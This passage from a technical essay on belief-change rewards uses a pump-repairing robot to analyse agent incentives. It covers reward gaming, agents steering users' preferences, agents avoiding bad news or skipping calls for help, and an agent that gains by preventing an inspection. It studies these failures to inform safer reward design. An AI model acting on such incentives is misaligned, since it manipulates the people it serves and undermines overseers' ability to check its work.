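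In direct learning, the agent instead assumes that there is one true utility function, which it cannot affect, and treats everything the user says or does as evidence about it. Everitt and colleagues show that such an agent's only possible reason to influence the evidence is to make it more informative. This result assumes that the feedback is private, as the predictive model had to be, and that it carries information only about what the user wants, not about how the world works.

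The outcome then depends on the likelihood, which is the probability of each piece of feedback given the true utility function and what the agent has done. The designer has to supply the likelihood, because the agent never observes the true function and so cannot learn the likelihood from experience. For the pump robot, the designer must specify how likely an owner who wants a working pump is to say "just the floor" after the robot has pressed for that answer. If the designer leaves the pressing out of the likelihood, the robot can again gain the 0.4.

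Methods for inferring what people want often assume that people act more or less rationally to get it. This assumption fails when the agent has tampered with the feedback or when people are still learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies an observer who infers a person's goal while that person is still getting better at pursuing it. The paper proves guarantees for some methods and shows that none are possible for others.

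Direct learning has at least become practical at a larger scale. Earlier experiments with assistance games, in which a person and an assistant share a goal that only the person knows, used about ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (2025) works with about 10^400 possible goals. This shows that an assistant can search a huge space of goals, but not that the assistant's likelihood is right.

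Neither remedy limits how the agent gets its information. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates the user. The answers might be truthful and the agent's beliefs about the user's wishes accurate, in which case a rule against biased learning would not forbid the interrogation. The agent would hold back only if it already gave enough weight to the user's wish to be left alone.

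Armstrong and colleagues add that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable, so designers have to decide a lot in advance. Everitt and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the agent plans as if its learning process will never change, so it does not resist if the user replaces that process.

### When the agent changes what people want

Direct learning assumes that the agent cannot change the true utility function. But suppose the pump robot spends a month praising clean floors, and its owner comes to care only about the floor as a result. The robot's new belief about the owner is then accurate. If the robot's designer defined utility by what the owner wants at the end, the reward of 0.4 does not come from a mistaken belief.

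Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Bob, who doesn't want a recommender system to show him conspiracy theories. If it shows him some anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. Scored by his wishes at the time, the first one gets −100 and each later one gets 100. A system that adds up these scores will convert Bob if it plans more than two steps ahead. A system that scores only by Bob's final wishes will convert him even if it plans a single step ahead. A belief-change reward comes close to this second system if the agent treats its owner's latest wishes as correct, because the total reward depends on the last estimate.

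Scoring by Bob's initial wishes would protect him, but it would also hold people to wishes they might have outgrown. It also doesn't remove the incentive to change people's wishes. Carroll and colleagues describe Derek, who longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial wish pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though that life scores −10 per step by his new wishes.

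They also consider scoring by the wishes people would have had without the system, which is close to the counterfactual method. This still fails Derek, who would have kept wanting to be a poet if nobody had interfered. It also drops the goal of helping people improve their wishes, which may be the whole purpose of a tutor or a therapy program. Each of the eight objectives they compare either allows unwanted influence or is too cautious to be much use. One of their own proposals accepts a policy only if it scores at least as well as doing nothing under every utility function the person might come to hold, and in Bob's case only doing nothing meets that condition.

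An agent with no incentive to change people's preferences can also change them by accident. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) compares this to the difference between safety and security in computing. A program that makes users type out a command before it deletes their files prevents slips but does not stop an attacker. Removing the agent's incentive stops it from acting like the attacker, but it may still accidentally change preferences that are easily disturbed.

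*Constructive Alignment* (2026) therefore proposes limits on how much a person's preferences change, whatever the cause. It compares the preferences a person is expected to have under the system's policy with those expected under a baseline policy, and caps the gap between them both at each step and in total over time. The owner's new enthusiasm for clean floors would count against the cap even if the robot had never intended it. The designer still has to choose the baseline, and the right choice varies with a person's culture and stage of life.

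## Will the agent avoid bad news or choose actions for the news they bring?

Even if the pump robot never tampers with its gauge or its owner's wishes, it still decides when to look at the gauge and what to do next. Looking gives it news about the pump. An action can also give it news, if the robots that take that action tend to be the ones that fail. Because a belief-change reward rises with good news and falls with bad news, the robot might learn to avoid looking, or to choose actions for what they indicate instead of what they achieve.

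### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected utility of a Bayesian agent. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, summarize the theorem as "look before you leap if looking is free", where "free" means that looking takes no money or time and forgoes no opportunities. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the argument back to Hosiasson in 1931 and to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

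Suppose the robot has repaired the pump once and can now stop or repair it again. As before, a repair fixes three out of four broken pumps, but the second repair uses a spare part, which lowers utility by 0.2.

| What the robot knows | Stop | Repair again | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has not looked | 0.800 | 0.750 | 0.800 |
| Gauge reads good (probability 0.74) | 0.973 | 0.793 | 0.973 |
| Gauge reads bad (probability 0.26) | 0.308 | 0.627 | 0.627 |

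If the robot looks first, its expected utility is 0.74 × 0.973 + 0.26 × 0.627 = 0.883. Without looking, it can expect at most 0.800, so looking adds 0.083.

The general result, with x for the possible readings and a for the actions, is:

Σ_x P(x) × max_a E[U | a, x] ≥ max_a Σ_x P(x) × E[U | a, x]

The agent picks the best action for each reading on the left side, and a single action for all readings on the right. An agent that looks at the reading could always ignore it and do what it would have done anyway, so the left side can't be smaller.

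The theorem carries over to a belief-change reward that meets the conditions given earlier, although the look itself still earns 0 on average.

The proof assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility, updates by Bayes' rule and doesn't affect the outcome by looking. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the general conclusion "clearly false" and examines the proof's assumptions. Ahmed and Salow question two of them.

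One assumption is that the agent learns from each observation exactly which of several non-overlapping possibilities is true. They imagine a clock with 60 unmarked positions and a viewer who can judge the hand's position only to within one step. If the hand points at 53, the viewer learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so a bet on "even" looks two-thirds likely to win, although the true number is odd. When the true number is even, a bet on "odd" looks equally good. If either bet costs 60 cents and pays a dollar, a viewer who looks first always buys the losing one. Every look would earn a belief-change reward of about 0.07, measured in dollars, just before a loss of 0.60. The pump robot avoids this problem because it knows exactly which reading it received, even though the reading may be wrong.

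Objections to Good's theorem also target its assumption that the agent maximizes expected utility. Suppose a lottery draws a number from 1 to 100. Most people prefer $5 million on numbers 2 to 11 over $1 million on numbers 1 to 11. If both options also pay $1 million on numbers 12 to 100, most people switch to the second, which is now a certain million. Suppose they can learn, before choosing, whether the number is above 11. If it is, their choice makes no difference. If it isn't, the two decisions are identical, so they would choose the same way in both. This would go against their original preference in at least one of the decisions, which gives them a reason to refuse the information there. Philosophers disagree about whether such preferences are rational, but Good's theorem doesn't apply to an agent that has them.

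### When falls count double

A designer might make the penalty for a fall in the estimate larger than the reward for an equal rise, perhaps to make the robot cautious. If falls count double, looking at the gauge after the first repair still has an expected gain of 0.128, but the expected loss is now 0.256, so each look carries an average net penalty of 0.128. That is more than the 0.083 the look is worth in the spare-part example, so the robot would skip a useful look.

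Kőszegi and Rabin (2009), in *Reference-Dependent Consumption Plans*, proposed a similar model of people, who get utility from consumption and also from changes in their beliefs about present and future consumption. A loss counts λ times as much as an equal gain, with λ greater than 1. The main version compares old and new beliefs percentile by percentile, but Kőszegi and Rabin note that comparing averages would make little difference to their findings. With averages, the news part of their model is a belief-change reward that penalizes falls more than it rewards equal rises.

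In their simplest example, a person will consume either 0 or 1 in the second period, with equal probability, and can see an early signal that is right with probability q. News in the first period counts γ times as much as news in the second. The person wants the signal only if:

γ < 2q − 1

If early news counts half as much, the person wants a signal that is right 90% of the time but not one that is right 70%. If early news counts in full, the person never wants a partial signal and is indifferent to a perfect one. The person will learn the truth anyway, and a partial signal adds the risk of raising hopes that are later disappointed.

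The pump robot would react the same way if it knew that an inspector was coming. When falls count double, it loses an average of 0.16 in reward from the inspector's verdict if it doesn't look first. If it does look first, it loses 0.128 from looking and another 0.075 from the verdict, for a total of 0.203. The inspection reduces the extra loss from looking early, because some of the bad news would have come anyway, but the robot still prefers to wait.

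Kőszegi and Rabin knew of no experiment in which researchers asked people directly whether they dislike piecemeal information, but they cite indirect evidence. In a 1997 experiment by Uri Gneezy and Jan Potters, people bet on a lottery with a two-in-three chance of losing their stake and a one-in-three chance of winning 2.5 times the stake. Those who saw the result of every round bet much less than those who saw only the combined result of three rounds. In a later experiment that varied separately how often people got feedback and how often they could change their bets, feedback explained most of the difference.

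People also avoid information that is useful and free, according to evidence that Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein review in *Information Avoidance*. For example, investors avoid looking at their portfolios when the stock market is down, which researchers call the ostrich effect. Rea, in an article also titled *Information Avoidance*, adds dieters who would rather not see the calories in a dessert and people at high risk of a disease who avoid screening. People may have several reasons for this, so the evidence doesn't establish that they follow Kőszegi and Rabin's formula. It does show that an intelligent agent can avoid useful news when the news is unpleasant.

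Whether the robot skips the look also depends on the assumptions behind its estimate. Suppose one assumption is that the robot will look and then make the best choice. The estimate then starts at 0.883, rises to 0.973 after a good reading and falls to 0.627 after a bad one. With falls counted double, the average reward for looking is −0.067. Skipping the look lowers the estimate to 0.800, which gives a reward of −0.166, so this robot looks.

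Another solution follows from a principle that Ahmed and Salow defend in place of Good's theorem. They hold that an agent should make its action depend on the answer to a question whenever it can do so freely. The agent doesn't have to learn the answer. For example, the robot could connect the gauge to a relay that starts a second repair if the reading is bad. Setting up the relay raises the estimate from 0.800 to 0.883, and the robot receives no bad news as long as it doesn't check whether the relay was triggered.

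### Putting off bad news

Discounting reduces the penalty for later falls in the agent's estimate. If the agent discounts its reward by a factor of 0.9 per step, a fall of 0.5 reduces its total reward by 0.45 if it comes after one step and by 0.17 if it comes after ten. If the job ends before the bad news arrives, there is no penalty.

Discounting alone doesn't make an honest look at the gauge less attractive, because it shrinks rises and falls in the estimate equally, so the average change stays at 0. The robot gains by waiting only if it can tell that the news will be bad before its estimate reflects this. Suppose the pump rattles before most bad readings, and the robot's policy has learned to recognize the sound. If the update rule uses only the gauge, the rattle doesn't change the estimate. The robot can then check the gauge at once when the pump is quiet, and delay or skip the check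 when it rattles.

In Kőszegi and Rabin's model, by contrast, if distant outcomes affect people less, they prefer to hear the whole truth early, while the outcome is still far off. The model gives news less weight the longer before the outcome it arrives, whereas ordinary discounting gives it less weight the further in the future it is. The first encourages early inspection and the second encourages delay, so a designer has to know which interval the program uses to discount news.

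With the γE_t − E_(t−1) form from potential-based shaping, the robot would not gain by delaying bad news within a job of fixed length, but it would still gain by putting off the news until the job was over.

### How an overconfident robot learns not to look

The average reward for looking is 0 only if the robot's estimate is calibrated. Suppose the robot believes that the pump works with probability 0.8, but for repairs like this one the true figure is 0.5. The gauge then reads "good" half the time:

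0.5 × 0.173 − 0.5 × 0.492 = −0.16

A robot that plans with its own beliefs expects an average reward of 0 from looking, so it has no reason to avoid it. But a robot trained by trial and error receives an average reward of −0.16 when it looks, so it learns not to look, even if it doesn't understand that its estimate is too high.

If the robot's estimate is too low instead, it learns to look. Suppose the estimate is 0.5 when the true value is 0.8. A good reading raises the estimate to 0.9 and a bad one lowers it to 0.1, so the average reward for looking is 0.74 × 0.4 − 0.26 × 0.4 = 0.19. Training therefore encourages the robot to correct underestimates and leave overestimates alone, which can make an overestimate last.

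Even a very useful look may earn no reward. Suppose the robot that can make a second repair for 0.2 believes the pump has a 0.8 chance of working, when the true chance is 0.5. If it looks and repairs the pump again after a bad reading, its estimate ends at 0.973 half the time and at 0.627 the other half. The average is 0.800, the same as its starting estimate, so the average reward is 0. Yet the look and the repairs actually raise the chance that the pump works from 0.50 to 0.84, a gain of 0.24 after paying for the parts. The reward doesn't reflect this gain because the robot already believed the pump was likely to work.

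### The spider and the closed eyes

Closing one's eyes after bad news arrives differs from refusing to look in the first place. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes gives the example of a large spider. Evolution could give the brain a detector that triggers a penalty when a spider is in view, but not one that directly detects a nearby spider that is out of sight. If the penalty depends only on what the animal sees, closing its eyes stops the penalty, and an animal learning from this reward would eventually learn that unseen spiders are fine.

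In Byrnes's solution, the brain generalizes before it issues the reward. Because the thought of a nearby spider resembles the sight of one, a learned predictor triggers a real penalty for both. The penalty continues when the eyes are closed, so the animal keeps treating the hidden spider as bad.

A reward based on belief has the same advantage. If the pump robot sees a bad reading and then covers the gauge, its estimate stays at 0.308, so a belief-level reward stays low and a belief-change reward for covering the gauge is zero. The robot can't undo bad news by looking away, but it can still avoid the news by covering the gauge before it first looks.

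For this to work, the agent must not unlearn the connection while its eyes are closed. Byrnes suggests that human compassion depends on a model that recognizes other people and learns only when they are physically present, though it still responds to thoughts about them at other times. If the model also learned while they were absent, people might learn from experience that harming an absent friend has no unpleasant consequences.

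Byrnes also points out that people can get a reward just by thinking, for instance when they realize that a confusing remark from an hour ago was a compliment. An ideal Bayesian agent would have worked this out at once, but a real program may take time to draw conclusions from its stored data. If its utility estimate changes only when it draws those conclusions, the program can avoid bad news by never thinking through a worrying record, even with the gauge in view.

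### News value

An agent can also get news from its own actions. The news value of an action a is E[U | a], the utility the agent would expect if it learned that it was going to take a. Evidential decision theory recommends the action with the highest news value. Causal decision theory instead evaluates an action by what it would cause, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains.

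Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, gives the formulas for an action A and two possible states of the world, S₁ and S₂:

evidential value = u(S₁, A) × P(S₁ | A) + u(S₂, A) × P(S₂ | A)

causal value = u(S₁, A) × P(S₁) + u(S₂, A) × P(S₂)

The states in the second formula are facts that the action can't change. The standard case of conflict is Newcomb's problem. One box contains $1,000, and a closed box contains either a million dollars or nothing. You can take both or only the closed one. A predictor put the million in the closed box only if it expected you to take that box alone. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, the evidential value is $900,000 for taking only the closed box and $101,000 for taking both. But the contents are already fixed, so taking both yields $1,000 more whatever the closed box contains.

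Lewis (1988), in *Causal decision theory*, accused evidential decision theory of "an irrational policy of managing the news". Gallow, in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, describes this policy as favoring actions that bring good news even when they make the world worse than the alternatives would. Lewis acknowledged that many philosophers who understood the issues well disagreed about Newcomb's problem. The choice that brings good news is harder to defend in the next case, which has no predictor.

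### The robot that doesn't call for help

Suppose half of all pump robots have a hidden fault. Faulty robots call a technician 90% of the time, and fault-free ones 10% of the time. A call raises the chance of success by 0.1 for both kinds.

| | Robot is faulty | Robot is sound | Estimate given the action | Average if all robots did this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Doesn't call | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.50 |

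Nine in ten robots that call are faulty, so the estimate given a call is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.36. For robots that don't call, it is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.74. Before the robot acts, the estimate is 0.55. The reward is therefore −0.19 for calling and 0.19 for not calling, although calling helps whether or not the robot is faulty.

The estimates are accurate. Someone who knows only that a robot has called should expect it to succeed 36% of the time. Using that number as a reward is a mistake because it combines the effect of the call with what the call reveals about the robot.

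If training then teaches every robot not to call, the true success rate falls from 0.55 to 0.50. If the update rule keeps its old statistics, the estimate rises to 0.74 for all of them, and the average reward rises from 0 to 0.19. With fresh statistics, the estimate would fall to 0.50. But if the few robots that still called were mostly faulty, calling would still lower the estimate, so the robots would still have a reason not to call.

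### An agent that knows its own inclinations

Some defenders of evidential decision theory reply that a sufficiently self-aware agent gets no such news from its actions. Huttegger traces this reply to Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey. Suppose you felt a tickle in your finger whenever the million was in the closed box. Once you had checked for the tickle, you would learn nothing more about the money from your choice. Eells argued that rational agents always have something like this tickle, because whatever leads an agent to a choice must work through its beliefs and desires. An agent that knows its own beliefs and desires therefore already has the information its choice would reveal.

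For the pump robot, the tickle could be an inclination to call, which the program can detect before the robot acts. Suppose 90% of faulty robots and 10% of sound ones have this inclination, and the fault affects calling only through it.

| | Calls | Doesn't call |
|---|---|---|
| Inclined to call | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Not inclined to call | 0.84 | 0.74 |

Once the estimate accounts for the inclination, calling is worth 0.1 more in both rows. An estimate based on the robot following its inclination falls from 0.55 to 0.36 as soon as an inclination to call appears. Calling then earns 0, and resisting the inclination earns −0.10.

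The reply works in this example because the program can measure the inclination and the fault acts only through it. In a neural network, the inclination may not be measurable. The reply also only moves the bad news to an earlier step. A training method that could shape the robot's inclinations might use the fall of 0.19 to train away the inclination to call.

Huttegger finds a similar gap in the philosophical argument, which doesn't explain where the agent's final beliefs and desires come from. Brian Skyrms described deliberation as a loop. Becoming more likely to choose an action gives the agent evidence about the state of the world, which changes the expected utilities and so the likely choice. Skyrms showed that on Eells and Jeffrey's view of deliberation, this process doesn't reliably bring the two theories into agreement. Huttegger offers models that bring them into agreement more reliably,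 and concludes that conflicts remain only when an agent expects not to be fully effective. A robot with a hidden fault that affects its choices may well be such an agent.

### Two decision theories in one system

*Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) studies an agent that chooses actions to maximize a score, an expected utility, given by an overseer that can be a person or a program. With a belief-change reward, the update rule serves as the overseer. Subtracting the previous estimate doesn't change which action scores highest, because that estimate is the same for every action.

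Such a system contains two decision theories. The overseer can calculate the reward R in either of two ways, where o is what it has observed:

R = E[U | a, o] or R = E[U | do(a), o]

The notation do(a), from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means that someone sets the action from outside, so the action carries no information about its usual causes. In the technician case, E[U | call] is 0.36 and E[U | do(call)] is 0.60. When the agent predicts its reward, it can likewise maximize either E[R | a] or E[R | do(a)].

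Oesterheld proved that what the overseer sees determines which of the two theories governs the system's behavior. If it sees only the action, each action has a fixed score, apart from any private information the overseer has, and both kinds of agent pick the action with the higher average score. If it sees enough of the outcome that the action adds no further information about utility, its two formulas give the same reward, and everything depends on how the agent predicts that reward. For the pump robots, this gives:

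| What the overseer sees | How it calculates the reward | Agent that maximizes E[R given a] | Agent that maximizes E[R given do(a)] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the action | E[U given a] | Doesn't call | Doesn't call |
| Only the action | E[U given do(a)] | Calls | Calls |
| The true outcome | Either way | Doesn't call | Calls |

The proof uses the law of iterated expectations, because the overseer may know more than the agent does.

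When the overseer sees only the action, a designer who wants robots to call for help can therefore simply calculate the reward with do(a). This makes the estimate less accurate. Oesterheld points out that even a causal decision theorist accepts E[U | a, o] as the best estimate of utility once the agent has acted. A program might need to keep both the do(a) estimate, which gives the robot the right incentive, and E[U | a, o], which best predicts whether its pump will work. To use do(a), it also needs a causal model of why robots call, which it can't get just from counting how often callers succeed.

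Oesterheld adds that if designers want the overseer's decision theory to determine the agent's choices, the overseer must assign the reward before seeing any results. That makes the reward less accurate and may slow learning. If the overseer uses both the action and its results, designers need to make the overseer's decision theory and the agent's agree.

The proofs cover single decisions by agents that already have a model of the world. Oesterheld leaves open which theory, if either, describes current reinforcement learning methods. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues) addresses that question for methods that learn the value of actions.

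### What changes when the true outcome is revealed

Suppose an inspector eventually opens every pump, and the robot receives a last reward equal to the true utility, U, minus its latest estimate. Its total reward is then U − 0.55, regardless of the estimates in between. For a faulty robot, the average total is −0.25 if it calls and −0.35 if it doesn't. For a sound robot, the averages are 0.35 and 0.25. Calling is better by 0.1 in both cases.

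Training can still miss this if it compares robots that chose to call with robots that didn't. The callers are mostly faulty, so their average total is −0.19, compared with 0.19 for the others. The training program can separate the effect of the call from the effect of the fault by deciding at random which robots call.

| | Reward for the action | Average reward at inspection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
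| Calls | −0.19 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Doesn't call | 0.19 | −0.24 | −0.05 |

The update rule in this table still treats a call as a sign of a fault, even though the call was random. The inspection corrects the mistake, and the robot learns to call.

The correction has to come soon if the robot discounts its rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, an inspection two steps after the call is worth 0.24 × 0.81 = 0.194, just enough to outweigh the penalty of 0.19. After three steps it is worth only 0.175, so the robot learns not to call.

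A final inspection also removes the overconfident robot's reason to avoid its gauge, provided that rises and falls count equally and the robot doesn't discount. If the robot believes 0.8 when the truth is 0.5, its total reward averages −0.3 whether or not it looks at the gauge first. Looking early only brings part of the bad news sooner, and the robot can now benefit from any repair the reading prompts. But it would gain 0.3 on average by preventing the inspection, so the inspector must come whether or not the robot cooperates.

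## What if the agent's estimate is wrong and nothing corrects it?

If a robot is too confident in its pump repairs, an inspector who opens every pump will eventually contradict it, but many tasks have no inspector. If the reward comes only from the robot's own beliefs, a mistaken belief produces a mistaken reward, and the robot gets no sign of the error.

Suppose the robot's spare parts come from a bad batch and its repairs do nothing. The pump works with probability 0.2 with or without a repair, but the robot still believes that a repair raises the probability to 0.8. If the robot received an outside reward of 1 each time the pump worked, it would average 0.2 where it expected 0.8, and temporal-difference learning would lower its estimate. With a belief-change reward, it receives 0.6 for every useless repair, so a hundred repairs give it a total of 60 without correcting its estimate.

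Later observations can correct the estimate without an outside reward, provided that the update rule leaves some probability that the estimate is wrong. Suppose the robot gives a probability of 99% to "repairs work as designed" and 1% to "repairs do nothing", and checks the gauge once at each pump. The gauge reads "good" 74% of the time after a repair that works and 26% of the time after a useless one. Each bad reading therefore multiplies the odds that repairs do nothing by 0.74 / 0.26, or 2.85, and each good reading divides them by the same number. The robot needs five more bad readings than good ones to change its mind, which takes about ten pumps on average if repairs really do nothing. It would never change its mind if its designer had set the first probability to 100%, or if it had no gauge.

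*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2025) describes a mistake of this kind in a simulated plant-watering robot. The robot gained 1 point for watering a dry plant and lost 1 for overwatering, but it could see these rewards only in the left half of the room. It trained a neural network to predict the reward and relied on the predictions everywhere. When the same plants grew in both halves, it did almost as well on the right as on the left. The researchers then added cacti to the right half, and the robot lost a point whenever it watered one. Because it never saw this penalty, it watered the cacti about as often as the other plants there, even though cacti looked different in its input.

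### The perceived reward

In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, Vanessa Kosoy analyzes agents whose true reward r depends on a hidden state s. Such an agent can use a perceived reward instead, which is the average of r over the states it thinks possible, given its history h:

r̃(h) = Σ_s P(s | h) × r(s)

This is the belief-level reward that Kaelbling and colleagues gave their agents. By the law of iterated expectations, replacing r with r̃ doesn't change the expected total for any policy:

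E[r(s_1) + γr(s_2) + …] = E[r̃(h_1) + γr̃(h_2) + …]

Both averages use the agent's prior, the probabilities it starts with. The substitution is therefore exact for an agent comparing its own plans, but it gives a designer no evidence that the prior is right.

The substitution does change the agent's Bayesian regret. To calculate regret, take each environment μ that the agent thinks possible. Compare the utility the agent would get there under its policy π with the utility of a reference agent that knew the environment from the start, then average the gaps:

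regret = Σ_μ P(μ) × [V*(μ) − V^π(μ)]

If an agent learns well, its regret per step shrinks towards zero as it gains experience. In a comment on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, Kosoy claims that every reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm must have this property for some natural prior.

Kosoy's example of the difference has two actions and two possible environments. In one environment, the first action always leads to a state with reward 1 and the second to a state with reward 0. In the other, it is the other way round. The agent receives the same observation whatever it does, so no experiment can show which environment it is in. If it gives each a probability of 0.5, the averages per step are:

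| | True reward | Perceived reward |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reference agent | 1 | 0.5 |
| Regret | 0.5 | 0 |

If regret is measured with the perceived reward, the reference agent knows what observations to expect but must calculate its reward as if it didn't know the environment. This knowledge gives it no advantage, because both environments produce the same observations. A designer would therefore conclude that the agent was perfect, even if it chose the wrong action at every step.

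An agent with a prior of 0.9 on the wrong environment always chooses the wrong action. Its perceived reward is 0.9 per step, but its true reward is 0. A belief-change reward wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the estimate would never change and so the reward would stay at 0.

### Rewards that an experiment can measure

This example is a problem because the reward depends on a difference with no observable consequences. Kosoy compares it to Alice, the malaria donor, caring about a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose existence affects nothing, instead of about people whose health someone could measure.

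Kosoy's remedy is to attach rewards to "instrumental states". An instrumental state lists the probability of everything the agent might observe from now on, for every way it might act. Two situations with the same list count as the same state. An instrumental reward function gives each state a number, and small changes in the probabilities change that number only slightly. The reward for a random mixture of two states must be the average of their rewards. The agent could not tell the mixture from a lottery between the two, so any other number would again depend on something unobservable.

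Kosoy proves that for every instrumental reward function, some experiment gives an unbiased estimate of the reward. An experiment here is a course of action that is certain to end, plus a rule for scoring what the agent observed. "Unbiased" means the average score equals the reward for the state where the experiment began.

For the pump robot, the experiment can be a single look at the gauge, with a score of 1.125 for "good" and −0.125 for "bad":

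working pump: 0.9 × 1.125 − 0.1 × 0.125 = 1

broken pump: 0.1 × 1.125 − 0.9 × 0.125 = 0

Each score is wrong, but the average over many pumps is the share that work. The robot's prior plays no part in the score, so the scores can show that the prior is wrong. If the robot believes 0.8 and the truth is 0.5, its scores will average 0.5. However, the scoring rule assumes that the gauge is right 90% of the time, so a gauge stuck at "good" would produce a score of 1.125 every time.

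An experiment can also ruin what it measures. Kosoy imagines a program whose goal is to make paperclips inside a closed box. It pulls levers to shape scrap metal, and sounds from the box give only hints of the result. Mice inside the box also cause damage. Opening a shutter gives a clear view but makes the machinery jerk and wreck the metal. The program should open the shutter only occasionally, to learn what the levers do, and otherwise keep it closed, even though this hides the paperclips.

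In another example, a robot has to sort gold and silver balls into bins by weight. It can see every ball and every bin, but it doesn't know which metal is heavier. If it wrongly believes that silver is heavier, a reward based on its beliefs will be positive for every ball it puts in the wrong bin. Weighing one ball of each metal would correct the mistake.

Kosoy also proves a bound on true regret for agents that can see the state but must discover what it is worth. The agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, acts on it for a while, and then runs the experiment before picking again. The proof assumes that experiments take a limited time on average and that no action does permanent damage.

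*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes a related problem, in which a utility function refers to objects in the agent's model of the world and the agent later replaces that model. In de Blanc's example, an agent wants to stand at the right end of a corridor with four squares, then discovers that the corridor has five. A program that matched the two models by their predictions found the right end again. Instrumental states make this matching unnecessary because every model makes predictions about observations. But a designer who starts with a goal written for one model still has to extend it to the others. Two extensions can assign different utilities without changing the agent's predictions, so no observation would reveal that the designer had chosen the wrong one.

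### Rewards after the agent's destruction

Some good outcomes happen only after the agent has stopped observing anything. Kosoy gives the example of a bodyguard robot that can save a person only by stepping in front of the bullets. In the mathematics, an agent acts and observes forever. A designer could add a "destroyed" observation that repeats from then on, but every kind of destruction would then lead to the same future observations. All kinds of destruction would therefore be one instrumental state with one reward, so the robot could not prefer a sacrifice that saves the person to one that achieves nothing.

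Kosoy considers treating the destroyed robot as a "ghost" that still observes the world but cannot act, and finds this too fragile to rely on. The designer could also allow rewards that nobody can observe and give up any guarantee that the agent will learn.

A belief-change reward is given when the robot's prediction changes, without waiting for the outcome. If the robot predicts that stepping forward will raise the person's chance of survival from 0.1 to 0.9, the program can give it a reward of 0.8 before the bullets arrive. The incentive is right if the prediction is right, but the robot will never learn whether it was.

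### The optimizer's curse

Estimates can mislead a planner even when they are right on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studies what happens when someone estimates the value of several options and picks the highest. Suppose ten plans all have a true value of 0, and the robot's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The robot picks the plan with the highest error, and on average that plan looks 1.54 better than it is. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces Smith and Winkler's results for fewer plans, and *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives a figure for thirty.

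| Number of plans | Average overestimate of the chosen plan |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 30 | about 2 |

The proof is short. Let c be the chosen plan and b the one that is truly best:

estimate(c) − true(c) ≥ estimate(c) − true(b) ≥ estimate(b) − true(b)

The left step holds because no plan has a higher true value than b, and the right step holds because no plan has a higher estimate than c. The last difference averages 0, so the overestimate of the chosen plan averages at least 0.

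With a belief-change reward, the robot gains from this error. Its estimate rises from 0 before it compares the ten plans to an average of 1.54 after it chooses one, so it receives an average reward of 1.54 for a choice that improved nothing. Comparing thirty plans would raise the reward to about 2. The robot therefore has a reason to generate more plans and to estimate them carelessly, since noisier estimates produce a higher maximum. A reward for the true outcome would cancel this gain.

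The curse is weaker when some plans really are better than others. For three plans with true values of −1, 0 and 1, Smith and Winkler first reported an average overestimate of 0.22, then raised it to 0.54 in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) after finding an error in their simulation. The planner picks the best of the three 73% of the time. Shared errors also do less harm than independent ones. If one faulty assumption raises or lowers every estimate by the same amount, it doesn't change which plan the planner picks.

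Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence and combine it with a prior by Bayes' rule. If true values and errors both follow normal distributions, the revised estimate is:

revised = m + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (estimate − m)

In this formula, m is the average true value, τ is the standard deviation of the true values, and σ is the standard deviation of the estimates' errors. If τ and σ are both 1, the highest of ten estimates is on average 2.18 above m. The formula halves this to 1.09, which is how far the chosen plan's true value is above m on average. A Bayesian robot with a correct prior makes this adjustment automatically, so the curse doesn't affect it. A neural network that outputs a single number for each plan may not make this adjustment.

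The adjustment lowers the robot's expectations, but it can change the robot's choice only when some estimates are noisier than others. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives the example of ten boxes of gold coins. One box is labeled 50, and that label is almost exact. The labels on the other nine can be wrong by up to 19, and the highest is 60. Each of those nine boxes actually holds 45 coins, so the box labeled 50 is the best choice.

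The remedy depends on the prior, and Ben-Haim asks where a planner is supposed to get one. Ben-Haim's alternative is to set a minimum acceptable result and choose the plan that can tolerate the largest error before it falls short:

robustness = (estimate − minimum) / size of typical error

If the minimum is 47 coins, and the typical error is 1 for the box marked 50 and 10 for the box marked 60, the first box scores 3 and the second scores 1.3. This method needs the size of the errors but no prior, and the answer depends on the minimum. With a minimum of 55, only the box marked 60 has a positive score.

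*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compared several statistical corrections for choosing the best performer in an experiment and found that none was best in every setting. The raw estimate worked best when the options differed greatly, while selecting on one part of the data and estimating on another worked best when the options were similar. A designer would therefore need some idea of how much the plans differ before choosing a correction.

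### Irreversible mistakes

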